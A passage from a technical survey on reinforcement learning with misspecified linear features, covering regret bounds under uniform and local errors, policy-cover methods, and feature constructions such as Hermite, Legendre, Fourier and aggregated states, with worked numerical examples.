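Besides an exactly linear process, Wang and colleagues tested their two variants of LSVI-UCB, which rarely update their policy, on a process with a known amount of misspecification. The process again has 13 features and ten steps per episode, with two states and 1,024 actions. Only one state gives a reward, which is 1 per step. In the other state, the chosen action determines the probability of moving to the rewarding state.

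To make the dynamics nonlinear, Wang and colleagues gave each action $a$ a random number $f(a)$ between 0 and $\zeta$ and a random target state. In the unrewarded state, the process follows the linear model with probability $1-f(a)$ and jumps to the target with probability $f(a)$. They used $\zeta = 0.05$, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, ran 2,500 episodes and averaged over 50 runs. One variant updated its policy in 50 equal batches, and the other updated only when the determinant of a data matrix had grown eightfold. Neither variant's bonus includes a term for the model's error. They plotted the average regret per episode and concluded that both variants perform reasonably well under considerable misspecification.

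The worst-case theorem gives no useful guarantee at these error levels. An episode can lose at most 10, but with constants and logarithms set to one, the theorem's bound on the extra loss per episode rises from 65 at $\zeta = 0.05$ to 520 at $\zeta = 0.4$. The smaller bound for Sup-LSVI-UCB is still 18 at $\zeta = 0.05$.

The test was also much milder than the worst case. In the exactly linear version, a policy that picks actions at random loses less than 2 per episode when starting in the unrewarded state. The loss is small because all actions are equivalent in the rewarding state and the process often returns there by chance. One wrong action changes the total reward by less than 1, whereas the theorem allows for an effect of up to $H = 10$.

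The errors were also random, so they partly cancel in the regression instead of all pushing in the worst direction. The stated $\zeta$ is an upper limit, and if $f(a)$ is uniform, the average total variation distance between the true and linear transitions is only about $\zeta/4$. The experiment therefore shows that LSVI-UCB does not break down under moderate random errors, but it provides little evidence about errors aligned with the directions in which the learner extrapolates, as in the LinUCB example.

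*Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) reports a more recent experiment with controlled errors, on one-step problems with many users who fall into groups with similar preferences. The rewards deviate from the linear model by up to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. In one set of runs, the algorithms received the true error level. In the other, labelled "unknown", they always assumed 0.2, which ranged from half to four times the true value. The paper reports that the results match its theory in both cases. It left LinUCB out of the comparison with known error levels because LinUCB was among the worst performers. The "unknown" runs test how sensitive the algorithms are to a wrong guess, but unlike Sup-LSVI-UCB, these algorithms still need a guess.

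## What if the features are wrong only for some states and actions?

The algorithms in the previous section don't need to know $\zeta$, but their loss still grows with the worst error anywhere in the environment, even if the learner almost never reaches the state where it occurs. Several algorithms have guarantees under a weaker condition, which limits only the average error over the states that a policy visits.

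### One rare state can make ζ useless

The factory machine's next condition depends on the strain $x$ through the features $(1-x,\ x)$. Suppose the machine can also jam. A machine that is not jammed jams at the next step with probability 0.001, whatever the operator does, and a jammed machine always breaks next, even if it is idle at zero strain. The linear model can represent the constant chance of a jam exactly because the two features add to 1, so it is exact for every machine that is not jammed. For an idle jammed machine, it gives "broken" a probability of 0 when the true probability is 1, so its total variation error there is 1.

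No other linear model does much better. An idle good machine and an idle jammed one have the same features, so a linear model makes the same prediction for both, but their possible next conditions don't overlap. Every linear model is therefore off by at least 0.5 for one of them, so $\zeta$ is at least 0.5. With two features and ten steps, even the smaller of the general bounds on the extra loss, $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$, is then at least 70.7 per episode, although the total reward in an episode is at most 10.

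The jam does far less harm than this because it happens in only about 1 per cent of episodes. If jammed machines followed the linear model instead, the value of any policy would change by at most $0.01\times 10 = 0.1$, so the best policy for the linear model is at most 0.2 worse than the optimal policy on the real machine.

*Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) contains a similar construction. It adds a flag to a linear MDP, and a given feature map is misspecified when the flag is on. The flag comes on with probability $\rho/H$ at each step, independently of the learner's actions, so it is on for at most $\rho$ steps per episode on average, however long the episode is.

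### Averaging the error over visited states

Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the maximum with an average. Let $d_h^\pi$ be the distribution of the state and action at step $h$ when the learner follows policy $\pi$. They assume that there are measures $\mu_h$ such that, for every policy $\pi$, every step $h$ and $\alpha = 1, 2, 3, 4$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^\pi}\Big[\big\|P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)-\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(\cdot)\rangle\big\|_{\text{TV}}^\alpha\Big] \le \zeta^\alpha,$$

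and they assume the same for the rewards. This is locally bounded misspecification. The error may be as large as 1 at some states and actions, provided that no policy reaches them often.

The powers make the condition stricter than a bound on the average error. In the jam example the average error is at most 0.001, but the average fourth power is also about 0.001, so $\zeta$ has to be about $0.001^{1/4} \approx 0.18$. The higher powers are bounded whenever the error is, so Li and Yang call them a minor requirement, but they increase the $\zeta$ in the regret bound.

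The condition must also hold for every policy, including bad ones. If the start state is fixed and the transitions are deterministic, some policy reaches each reachable state-action pair with probability one, so the local error is as large as the uniform error over reachable pairs. The condition is weaker than a uniform bound only when randomness makes the states with large errors unlikely under every policy, as with the jam.

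### Learning from whole trajectories

Researchers first proved this kind of robustness for policy-based methods, which improve a policy directly instead of deriving it from estimated values or a model of the dynamics. One of them is PC-PG, or "policy cover-policy gradient" (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020). It uses discounted rewards, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$. Each round, the algorithm adds one policy to the policy cover, a list of all the policies it has trained.

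1. It runs the newest policy, adds the features it meets to a data matrix like $\Lambda_h$, and marks every state-action pair whose features the matrix covers poorly as unfamiliar. Each unfamiliar pair earns a bonus of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest total reward possible.
2. To evaluate its current policy, it runs a random policy from the cover for a random number of steps and then switches to the current policy until a random stopping time. The rewards after the switch add up to an unbiased estimate of the current policy's Q-value at the switching point.
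3. It fits a linear function to many such totals.
4. In familiar states, it shifts probability towards the actions with the highest fitted values. In other states, it tries unfamiliar actions at random.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, it adds the best resulting policy to the cover.

The regression never fits its own earlier output, as in the simulator method of Lattimore and colleagues. LSVI-UCB does fit its own earlier estimates, so if its estimate for a jammed machine is too high, that error enters the targets for all the states that lead to a jam. Taking the maximum over actions also favours estimates that are too high.

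Agarwal and colleagues measure the remaining error with a quantity called the transfer error. Take the linear function that best fits the current policy's Q-values, without the bonus, on the states and actions that the cover visits. Then measure its mean squared error on the states that a comparison policy $\pi^*$ visits, with actions chosen uniformly at random. If this error never exceeds $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ during the run, then with high probability the final policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

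$$V^{\hat\pi} \ge V^{\pi^*} - \varepsilon - \frac{\sqrt{2A\,\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ shrinks with more data. The number of samples is polynomial in the effective number of features and does not depend on the number of states. In an exactly linear MDP, the transfer error is zero.

Errors at states that $\pi^*$ never visits don't matter unless they distort the fit at the states it does visit. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a process that starts with a choice between two actions. The left action gives reward $\tfrac12$ and leads to a state that the learner never leaves. The right action leads into a binary tree of depth $H$. The state-action pairs on the left path and the right action each have their own feature. The features inside the tree can be anything perpendicular to those outside it.

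A linear MDP would need about $2^H$ features to describe this tree, or about a million for $H = 20$. Since the process is deterministic, the local error of Li and Yang is close to 1. PC-PG still finds a policy with value at least $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ from a polynomial number of samples, because the transfer error for the left path is zero.

An algorithm that builds one estimate on another may fail here. The right action has its own feature, so the algorithm can set that action's value equal to its estimate of the tree's value. If bad features lead it to estimate 0.6 when no path is worth more than 0.3, it goes right and loses at least 0.2. Agarwal and colleagues argue this but do not prove that any particular algorithm fails. Their own guarantee also depends on the perpendicular features, because without them errors in the tree could spoil the estimates on the left. And if the tree contained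 a path worth more than $\tfrac12$, PC-PG might not find it.

The guarantee is much weaker for the jammed machine. The linear fit can be off by 10 at a jam, so even if it is accurate everywhere else, the mean squared error can be $0.001\times 100 = 0.1$. With two actions and $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, the bound on the loss is 6.3, while the real loss is at most 0.2. The gap is large because the theorem uses the square root of the mean squared error, which turns a probability of 0.001 into a factor of about 0.03.

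Agarwal and colleagues avoid the square root when the features only sort state-action pairs into groups. The extra loss is then $2/(1-\gamma)^3$ times the average error of the groups that the comparison policy visits. But they define a group's error as the largest disagreement between any two of its members, so one rare jammed state grouped with common states makes the whole group count as wrong. The result helps when a good policy avoids the bad groups.

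The PC-PG experiments are more about exploration than model error. On a task with a 15-step combination lock, PC-PG with neural networks succeeded in all 20 runs. PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, failed in every run, and PPO with an added exploration bonus succeeded in 55 per cent of runs.

### The price in samples

Whenever PC-PG changes its policy, its earlier totals become out of date and it has to collect new ones. Li and Yang report that the best policy-based method of this kind needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$ for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, while value-based and model-based methods need $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with all other factors set to one, that is a million samples versus ten thousand.

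Policy-based methods no longer need these extra samples when the model is correct. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) gives a method that trains a policy (the actor) together with a value estimate (the critic), and its sample complexity scales as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for general function classes. The best earlier method of this type needed at least $1/\varepsilon^3$. For linear MDPs, *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) matches the best known dependence on $\varepsilon$, whether or not the learner reuses old data. These results do not establish how such methods behave under local errors. A method that saves samples by fitting its critic to its own earlier estimates would lose the property that protects PC-PG.

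### Robustness without fresh trajectories

Li and Yang asked whether value-based and model-based methods can tolerate local errors and keep the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. They proved that both can, with regret of order

$$\text{poly}(dH)\cdot\big(\sqrt K + K\zeta\big)$$

for a local error $\zeta$. Their framework, LBM-UCB, has four steps in each episode.

1. Find the function (or transition model) in the given class that best fits all past data.
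2. Form a confidence set of all the members of the class that lie within a certain distance of this best fit.
3. Choose the most optimistic member of the set.
4. Run its policy and add the new data.

As with the nonlinear classes in the previous section, the distance in step 2 has to cover the model's error as well as random noise. Li and Yang therefore add a bias term that grows like $\zeta\sqrt k$ with the number of episodes $k$. For linear features, this gives LSVI-UCB with the growing bonus of Jin and colleagues, except that $\zeta$ is now the local error.

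The proof changes in two places. The first is how it handles model errors at past data points. Jin and colleagues assume that each error could be the largest possible, whereas Li and Yang bound the sum of the squared errors. The learner's own policies produced the data, and the average squared error under each of those policies is small, so the sum over $k$ episodes is at most of order $kH^2\zeta^2$, plus a term for random variation that grows only logarithmically.

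The second change concerns optimism. With a uniform error, the estimate $Q_h$ is nearly optimistic in every state. With a local error, it can be far too low in a state where the model is badly wrong. The regret bound, however, needs optimism only for the value at the start of the episode. Li and Yang imagine that in every episode a second agent also follows the optimal policy in the same environment and that the learner never sees its data. At each pair on this imagined path, the learner's estimate falls short of the optimal value by at most two amounts:

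- the model's error at that pair, which is at most $3H$ times the transition error plus the reward error
- the average shortfall at the next step

Since the pairs follow the optimal policy's distribution, the first amount is at most $4H\zeta$ on average. Over $H$ steps, the shortfall is at most $4H^2\zeta$ per episode, which is the slack Jin and colleagues found for uniform errors. Random variation around this average adds only a term that grows like $\sqrt K$.

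For linear features, the regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K} + \zeta dH^2K$, the same as for LSVI-UCB with a uniform error. Li and Yang credit Agarwal, Song and colleagues with the first such result, in 2023. Li and Yang's main contribution is to extend it to general function classes, where the extra loss per episode is of order $\zeta\sqrt{D}\,H^{3/2}$ for the value-based method and $\zeta\sqrt D\,H$ for the model-based one. In these two bounds, $D$ is the eluder dimension and $\zeta$ measures errors in predicted values, which can be $H$ times as large as errors in probabilities.

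The table applies the linear bound to the machine, with $d = 2$, $H = 10$, and constants and logarithms set to one. The first column is the probability of a jam at each step. The last column uses the root-mean-square error as $\zeta$. Li and Yang need the fourth power only to limit random variation, and the average squared error is enough for that here because no single error exceeds 1.

| Chance of a jam | Largest real loss | Bound with ζ as defined | Bound with root mean square |
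|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.2 | 36 | 6.3 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.002 | 11 | 0.63 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.00002 | 3.6 | 0.063 |

The LSVI-UCB bound with a uniform error is at least 100 in every row. As defined, the local bound becomes informative only when the chance of a jam is below about $6\times10^{-6}$. The sharper version is still far above the real loss. Least squares causes this gap because it squares errors, so a rare large error affects the fit much more than its average size suggests.

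### When the learner does not know the local error

The bias term requires knowing $\zeta$, but Li and Yang remove this requirement with a wrapper around the base algorithm. The wrapper runs in epochs that all use the same start state. In epoch $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, the base algorithm assumes an error of $2^{-i}$ and runs for $4^i$ episodes. If the average reward per episode differs from the previous epoch's by more than a constant times $2^{-i}$, the wrapper stops running the base algorithm. For each remaining episode, it picks a policy at random from those of the previous epoch.

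As long as the assumed error is at least the true one, the base algorithm's guarantee holds in every epoch, so its average reward stays close to optimal and changes little between epochs. Once the assumed error is too small, the policies may get worse, but the test detects any large decline. If the test keeps passing, the changes it allows add up to less than a constant times $\zeta$, because each is half the size of the one before. In both cases, the final policy is nearly as good as the one from the last epoch in which the assumed error was large enough. Li and Yang prove that the total regret has the same order as when $\zeta$ is known.

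The wrapper can test an epoch only after it ends, and each epoch is three times as long as all the earlier ones together. A learner may therefore spend many episodes on a guess that is too small before it goes back. The user also has to set the threshold's constant, which depends on $d$ and $H$.

### Errors along the algorithm's own backups

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* relaxes the uniform condition differently. It counts errors only for the Bellman backups that the algorithm performs, but each backup's error is still the maximum over all states and actions.

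This doesn't help with the jam, because the idle good machine and the idle jammed machine still have the same features. If the next value is 9 for one and 0 for the other, every linear function is off by at least 4.5 at one of them. The paper's misspecification term, $\eta H^3\zeta^2$ per episode, would then be about $20{,}000\,\eta$. The paper lists measuring errors on the states that policies visit as future work.

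### When the data come from other states

Li and Yang's guarantee holds because the error is small on average under every policy. With a fixed data set, we may know only that the error is small on average over the data. The average error can be larger under the learned policy if that policy visits other states.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* shows how this happens even when the class contains a function that is accurate everywhere. Suppose 1 per cent of the training data come from one region, but all the cases that matter later lie inside it. The learner chooses between two functions. The first is off by 0.05 everywhere, while the second is exact outside the region and off by slightly less than 0.5 inside it.

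On the training data, the first function has a mean squared error of 0.0025, and the second has slightly less than $0.01\times 0.5^2 = 0.0025$. With unlimited data, least squares therefore picks the second function, although its squared error inside the region is almost 0.25, almost a hundred times that of the first. In general, if some cases are up to $C$ times as likely in use as in training, least squares can multiply the squared error by $C$.

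The paper fixes this problem with disagreement-based regression. The method compares the squared errors of every pair of candidate functions, using only the data points where the two differ by at least $3\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the uniform error of the best candidate. The method then picks the function whose worst result across these comparisons is best. In the example, the two functions differ by only 0.05 outside the region, below the threshold of 0.15, so the method uses only the points inside the region and picks the first function. With enough data, the squared error is at most $17\varepsilon^2$, whatever $C$ is. An extension chooses the threshold from the data when the learner doesn't know $\varepsilon$. However, the method does not appear to be computationally tractable.

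For learning from a fixed data set, the method reduces the loss due to misspecification from order $\varepsilon\sqrt C/(1-\gamma)$ to order $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $C$ bounds how many times more often any policy in question visits a state-action pair than the data do. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $C = 100$, $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ and constants set to one, this loss falls from 1 to 0.1. The lower bounds of Du and colleagues and of Lattimore and colleagues imply that no sample-efficient method can avoid the factor $\sqrt C$ if the data cover only the feature directions and not the states themselves. In that case, $C$ measures coverage of those directions.

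The repair requires the class to contain a function that is accurate at every state. If the error is small only on average over the data, the class might contain only a function that is badly wrong at rare states, and a learner that has to choose from the class cannot do better. A local error and a change of distribution are therefore harder to handle together than separately. A learner can tolerate a completely wrong prediction at a rare state if no policy it might follow visits that state much more often than it appears in the data.

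Learners that work from fixed data often use pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the data hardly cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimism does not protect against a wrong function class, because the bias doesn't appear as uncertainty where data are plentiful. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies data that cover only one reference policy, but it measures misspecification by the inherent Bellman error, which is again a maximum over states. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, current theory does not fully describe how the errors from poor coverage and wrong features combine.

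## Can features be chosen so that nonlinear dynamics are nearly linear?

A designer can usually reduce $\zeta$ by adding features, but each added feature increases the data the learner needs and usually increases the amplification of the remaining error. In noisy systems with few state variables, the error shrinks so fast that a small number of features is enough. With many state variables or rougher dynamics, the general guarantees become uninformative, and the useful results rely on special features that keep the amplification small.

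### Noise makes nonlinear motion linear in features

A linear MDP does not require the state to move linearly. Take a system with one state variable whose next state is $s' = f(s,a) + \sigma\epsilon$, where $f$ is any nonlinear function and $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. Write $x = f(s,a)/\sigma$ and $y = s'/\sigma$, and let $g$ be the standard Gaussian density. A classical identity expands the density of $y$ as

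$$g(y-x) = \sum_{n=0}^\infty x^n\cdot\frac{g(y)\,\mathrm{He}_n(y)}{n!},$$

where $\mathrm{He}_n$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $n$. In each term, the first factor depends only on the current state and action, and the second depends only on the next state. The transitions are therefore exactly linear in the features $1, x, x^2, \dots$, whatever $f$ is. The designer can add the reward as one more feature.

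Even when $f$ is a linear function of $s$ and $a$, the transition probabilities are not linear in $s$ and $a$, and an exact model still needs the same infinite list of features.

A learner can use only finitely many features. If it keeps the first $d$ powers, the Hermite polynomials' orthogonality limits the total variation error to

$$\zeta \le \frac12\Big(\sum_{n\ge d}\frac{x^{2n}}{n!}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

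If $|f|$ is at most $\sigma$, the bound is 0.05 for five features and 0.0003 for ten. If $|f|$ can reach $3\sigma$, the bound is 0.0075 for 30 features and 0.000008 for 40. With constants and logarithms set to one, the extra loss $\zeta dH^2$ of LSVI-UCB for ten features, ten steps and $|f|\le\sigma$ is about 0.3 per episode out of a possible 10.

This list gets longer as the noise gets weaker, growing roughly as the square of $|f|/\sigma$. Without noise, the earlier argument for the binary tree applies, so an accurate linear model needs almost as many features as there are distinct next states.

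The list of features also grows quickly with the number of state variables, because it must include products of powers. With six variables and the length of $f$ at most $\sigma$, an error bound of 0.0003 requires 5,005 features, which makes $\zeta dH^2$ equal to 138. With 38,760 features, $\zeta dH^2$ drops below 2, but the other term of the regret bound is uninformative for the first $6\times10^{15}$ episodes.

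Ren and co-workers use a different expansion of the same density. In Ren, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Nonlinear Control via Finite-dimensional Spectral Dynamic Embedding*, the Gaussian density is an average of waves with random frequencies $\omega$. Since

$$\cos(\omega(f-s')) = \cos\omega f\,\cos\omega s' + \sin\omega f\,\sin\omega s',$$

each frequency supplies two features, $\cos\omega f$ and $\sin\omega f$. With $m$ random frequencies, the error in any policy's Q-function falls like $1/\sqrt m$. The Nyström method, which computes features from a sample of states, achieves $1/m$ or better if the eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel decay fast enough.

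These are mean-square errors over the states that a policy visits in the long run, so they cannot replace $\zeta$ in the theorem of Jin and colleagues and are closer to the local errors of the previous section. The truncated transition "probabilities" can also be negative, so the usual proof, which compares the learned process with the real one, does not work. Ren and colleagues instead bound the error of the fitted Q-function directly.

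The number of samples their bound requires depends heavily on the choice of features. Suppose rewards are at most 1, the discount factor is 0.9 (so values are at most 10), and all constants in the bound are 1. Reaching an approximation error of 1 then takes 10,000 random frequencies, and the bound requires $10^{26}$ samples to bring the statistical error down to 1 as well. If the eigenvalues decay very fast, nine Nyström features computed from 100 sampled states are enough, and the bound requires about 50 million samples.

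All these features are functions of $f$, so the designer must already know the dynamics and uses the samples only for planning. If $f$ is unknown, the features must be functions of the state and action alone.

### How many features to use

Suppose that the best error with $d$ features is $\zeta = d^{-a}$, where a larger $a$ means that the error falls faster. With $H$ fixed, the LSVI-UCB bound is of order

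$$\sqrt{d^3T} + \zeta dT = d^{3/2}T^{1/2} + d^{1-a}T.$$

The two terms are equal when $d = T^{1/(2a+1)}$, and the regret is then of order $T^{(a+2)/(2a+1)}$. For $a = 2$ this is $T^{4/5}$. With $T = 10^{10}$ steps, the best choice is 100 features, which gives $\zeta = 0.0001$ and an average loss of 0.01 per step. Ten features would give an average loss of about 0.1, mostly from the model's error, and 1,000 would give about 0.3, mostly from noise.

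If $a$ is 1 or less, the bound gives no guarantee, because $\zeta d = d^{1-a}$ does not shrink as the designer adds features. Algorithms whose bounds multiply the error by $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$ need only $a > \tfrac12$. For $a = 2$, the regret is of order $T^{3/4}$ for Sup-LSVI-UCB and $T^{7/10}$ for ELEANOR.

### Polynomial features for smooth dynamics

The exponent $a$ depends on how smooth the dynamics are. Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs*, study MDPs whose states and actions together have $D$ continuous variables, each between $-1$ and 1. They assume that the probability density of every next state, as a function of the current state and action, has $q$ bounded derivatives ($\nu+1$ in their notation). Their features are products of Legendre polynomials and are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different features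 integrates to zero over $[-1,1]^D$.

Polynomials of degree up to $N$ approximate such a density with an error of order $N^{-q}$, and a basis for them has at most about $N^D$ elements, so $a = q/D$. This bounds the error in the density at each next state, which normally isn't enough to bound the total variation error. It is enough here because the states lie in a cube of volume $2^{D_S}$, where $D_S$ is the number of state variables, so a density error of $e$ gives a total variation error of at most $2^{D_S-1}e$.

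Running LSVI-UCB on these features gives regret of order

$$H^{3/2}K^{(2D+q)/(D+2q)},$$

which is the formula above with $a = q/D$. The method runs in polynomial time but needs $q > D$, which means more bounded derivatives than there are variables. A pendulum has an angle, a speed and a torque, so it needs at least four derivatives, and six give $a = 2$. A robot arm with six joints has 18 variables. With 19 derivatives, its regret grows like $K^{55/56}$, and halving the average loss takes about $7\times10^{16}$ times as many episodes.

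Gaussian noise around an infinitely smooth $f$ satisfies the assumption for every $q$, and the rate approaches $\sqrt K$ as $q$ grows. But the derivatives get larger as the noise shrinks, and the rate does not include their size. A deterministic system fails the assumption even if its motion is smooth, because the probability of a given next state jumps between zero and one.

Maran and colleagues therefore also study a weaker condition, which covers deterministic systems and only requires a Bellman step to turn smooth functions into smooth functions. Under this condition, ELEANOR with Legendre features has regret that grows more slowly than $K$ if $q > D/2$, but the bound grows exponentially with $H$. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth for a class that includes all Lipschitz processes. In a Lipschitz process, nearby state-action pairs have nearby rewards and next-state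 distributions, but a small difference between two states can still double at every step.

In their simulations, the choice of basis mattered as well as the number of features. The system moves linearly with Gaussian noise, and a nonlinear map then sends the state into the unit ball. Over 500 episodes of 20 steps, the learner using ordinary polynomials ($1, x, y, x^2, \dots$) of degree 3 or 4 made no significant progress in either of two environments. With Legendre polynomials of the same degrees, it found good policies in both.

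Both sets of polynomials can represent the same functions, so the difference must come from the regression penalty and the bonus, which depend on how the features are scaled and how much they overlap. Degree 4 learned more slowly than degree 3 but reached a higher return in one environment, as the trade-off between $d$ and $\zeta$ predicts.

### Why groups of similar states avoid the amplification

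A regression's prediction is a weighted sum of past observations, so a model error of up to $\varepsilon$ at each observation can shift the prediction by as much as $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For the factory machine with data at strains 0.4 and 0.6, the prediction at full strain puts weight $-2$ on the first observation and 3 on the second. The absolute values add up to 5, which is why an error of 0.1 became 0.5.

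Grouping state-action pairs keeps the model's error from growing, however many groups there are. Each of the $M$ groups has one feature, equal to 1 for state-action pairs inside the group and 0 elsewhere. After $n$ visits to a group, the prediction for that group gives each of those visits weight $1/(n+1)$ and all other data weight 0. These weights add up to less than 1, so they do not amplify the error.

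Averaging observations from the same group protects the prediction because it never extrapolates. Features that are nonnegative and add up to 1 do not provide this protection by themselves. Jin and colleagues give such features as a standard example of a linear MDP, and the factory machine's features have this form.

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (2019) proves a regret bound for a learner that uses groups, of order

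$$\sqrt{H^5MK} + \varepsilon HK,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the grouping. The number of groups affects only the first term. The final loss per step is of order $\varepsilon$, and no algorithm can reduce the first term below order $\sqrt{H^3MK}$ in general. With 10,000 groups, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the lasting loss is about 0.1 per episode, while a general bound with a factor of $\sqrt M$ on the error would give 10.

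The grouping only has to suit the optimal policy, whereas the linear MDP assumption requires it to suit every policy. The exponentially hard problems described earlier, in which only the optimal Q-function is linear, rely on features that overlap slightly and can far outnumber the dimensions. Groups, by contrast, do not overlap, and a learner can visit all $M$ of them. Van Roy and Dong similarly call the features in the haystack examples uninformative, even though those features allow an accurate approximation.

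The number of groups needed grows quickly with the number of variables, $D$. If the values change at a bounded rate, $M$ groups give an error $\varepsilon$ of order $M^{-1/D}$, and choosing $M$ to balance $\sqrt{MK}$ against $\varepsilon K$ gives regret of order $K^{(D+1)/(D+2)}$. This matches the best known rate for Lipschitz processes, but dividing each of the robot arm's 18 variables into ten intervals would make $10^{18}$ groups. Extra smoothness does not help, because the estimate is constant within each group.

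Kernel smoothing has the same protection. It estimates transitions from a weighted average of nearby observations, without fixed features. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (Long, Li and Wu, 2026) proves regret of order $K^{(D+D_S)/(D+D_S+1)}$ for Lipschitz processes, with a better dependence on $H$ than earlier kernel-smoothing methods. For the pendulum, the exponent is $5/6$, compared with $4/5$ for groups.

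### Local polynomials

Groups can be combined with polynomials to use smoothness without the full amplification. *Local Linearity* (Maran, Papini and colleagues, 2024) divides the state-action space into small regions. Its algorithm, CINDERELLA, follows ELEANOR but fits a separate polynomial in each region by an independent regression, so an error in one region does not distort the fit in another. With $N$ regions, $d$ features in each and inherent Bellman error $\mathcal I$, the extra loss is of order $\sqrt d\,\mathcal I$ per step, compared with $\sqrt{Nd}\,\mathcal I$ for ELEANOR with all $Nd$ features at once. For 1,000 regions with ten features each, the factor falls from 100 to about 3.

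The theorem assumes that a Bellman step turns any bounded function into one with $q$ bounded derivatives, which requires noise in the dynamics. Each region's features are the terms of a Taylor polynomial around its centre, so the error in a region of width $w$ is of order $w^q$. The regret bound is of order $K^{(q+2D)/(2q+2D)}$ in $K$, which always grows more slowly than $K$, and is polynomial in $H$.

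The table compares the methods for fixed $H$ and an error of $d^{-a}$. Here $d$ is the number of regions for CINDERELLA and the number of groups for the group-based method. The last two columns show how regret grows.

| Method | Regret bound | Requires | $a=1$ | $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | $\sqrt{d^3T}+\zeta dT$ | $a>1$ | no guarantee | $T^{4/5}$ |
| Sup-LSVI-UCB | $\sqrt{d^3T}+\zeta\sqrt d\,T$ | $a>\tfrac12$ | $T^{7/8}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
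| ELEANOR | $d\sqrt T+\zeta\sqrt d\,T$ | $a>\tfrac12$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{7/10}$ |
| CINDERELLA | $d\sqrt T+\zeta T$ | $a>0$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Groups | $\sqrt{dT}+\zeta T$ | $a>0$ | $T^{2/3}$ | out of reach |

For the robot arm with 19 derivatives, CINDERELLA's exponent is $55/74$, so halving the average loss multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 15 instead of $7\times10^{16}$. But each region then needs about nine billion Taylor terms, and this number multiplies the regret. The algorithm is computationally inefficient because it uses ELEANOR's search.

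These exponents date from 2024 and may not be the best known. Maran and colleagues mention a bound by Vakili and Olkhovskaya for Matérn kernels, a standard family of smooth function classes, but could not verify its proof. The bound would give the exponent $(a+1)/(2a+1)$, which matches the last row of the table. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (May 2026) still listed an algorithm by Maran and colleagues as the only one known to have sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels. *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) studies the best achievable rate.

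### Blurring the queries

A learner with a simulator can avoid the amplification even with a single set of global features. In Maran, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *Projection by Convolution*, the features are sine and cosine waves up to a frequency $N$. The general bound fails when $D > 2q$, because the factor $\sqrt d \approx N^{D/2}$ grows faster than the approximation error $N^{-q}$ shrinks. The method changes what the regression has to fit:

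1. To learn the value at a point $z$, the learner queries the simulator at $z+\eta$, where $\eta$ is random noise. The average answer is then a blurred version of the true function.
2. With a suitable noise distribution, the blur removes every wave above frequency $N$ and leaves those up to $N/2$ unchanged. The blurred function is exactly linear in the features.
3. The ideal blur has negative parts, so it isn't a probability distribution. The learner draws separate samples for the positive and negative parts and subtracts them with the right weights.
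4. Since the regression now fits an exactly linear function, no model error remains for it to amplify. The only approximation error is the difference between the true function and its blur, which is within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(2+D/q)}$ samples, and no method can improve this exponent. With constants set to one, the pendulum at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ needs 100,000 samples with one derivative and about 300 with six. The real constants are exponential in both $H$ and $D$, which is unavoidable for Lipschitz processes.

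The method also requires periodic functions and a correct value for $q$. If the designer assumes too many derivatives, the learner uses too few waves and may never reach the target accuracy. Assuming too few only increases the number of samples needed.

### Features of the average motion and learned features

With Gaussian noise, a learner can also model the average next state $f(s,a)$ instead of the transition probabilities. Suppose $f(s,a) = W\phi(s,a)$, so that $s'$ is $W\phi(s,a)$ plus noise, where $\phi$ consists of $d_\phi$ known features and the matrix $W$ is unknown. Expressing the transition probabilities linearly still takes infinitely many features, but the learner only has to estimate $W$. *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) bounds the eluder dimension of functions of this form by about $4.7\,d_\phi$ times a logarithm, so the amount of data needed depends on $d_\phi$.

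Errors in the predicted mean next state cause errors in the next-state probabilities. Fan and Ming (2021), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling*, prove that the distance between two next-state distributions with the same symmetric noise is at most a constant times the distance between their means. For Gaussian noise, an error in the mean of a tenth of the standard deviation gives a total variation distance of 0.04. Over ten steps, that can change the predicted next value by up to 0.4. If the standard deviation is ten times smaller, the same error in the mean gives a distance of 0.38.

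Their regret bound is of order $H^{3/2}d_\phi\sqrt T$, averaged over a prior distribution of possible environments. In each episode, the learner draws one model from its posterior and plans as if that model were true. Optimistic methods have to search a confidence set, as ELEANOR does for the weights of its Q-functions.

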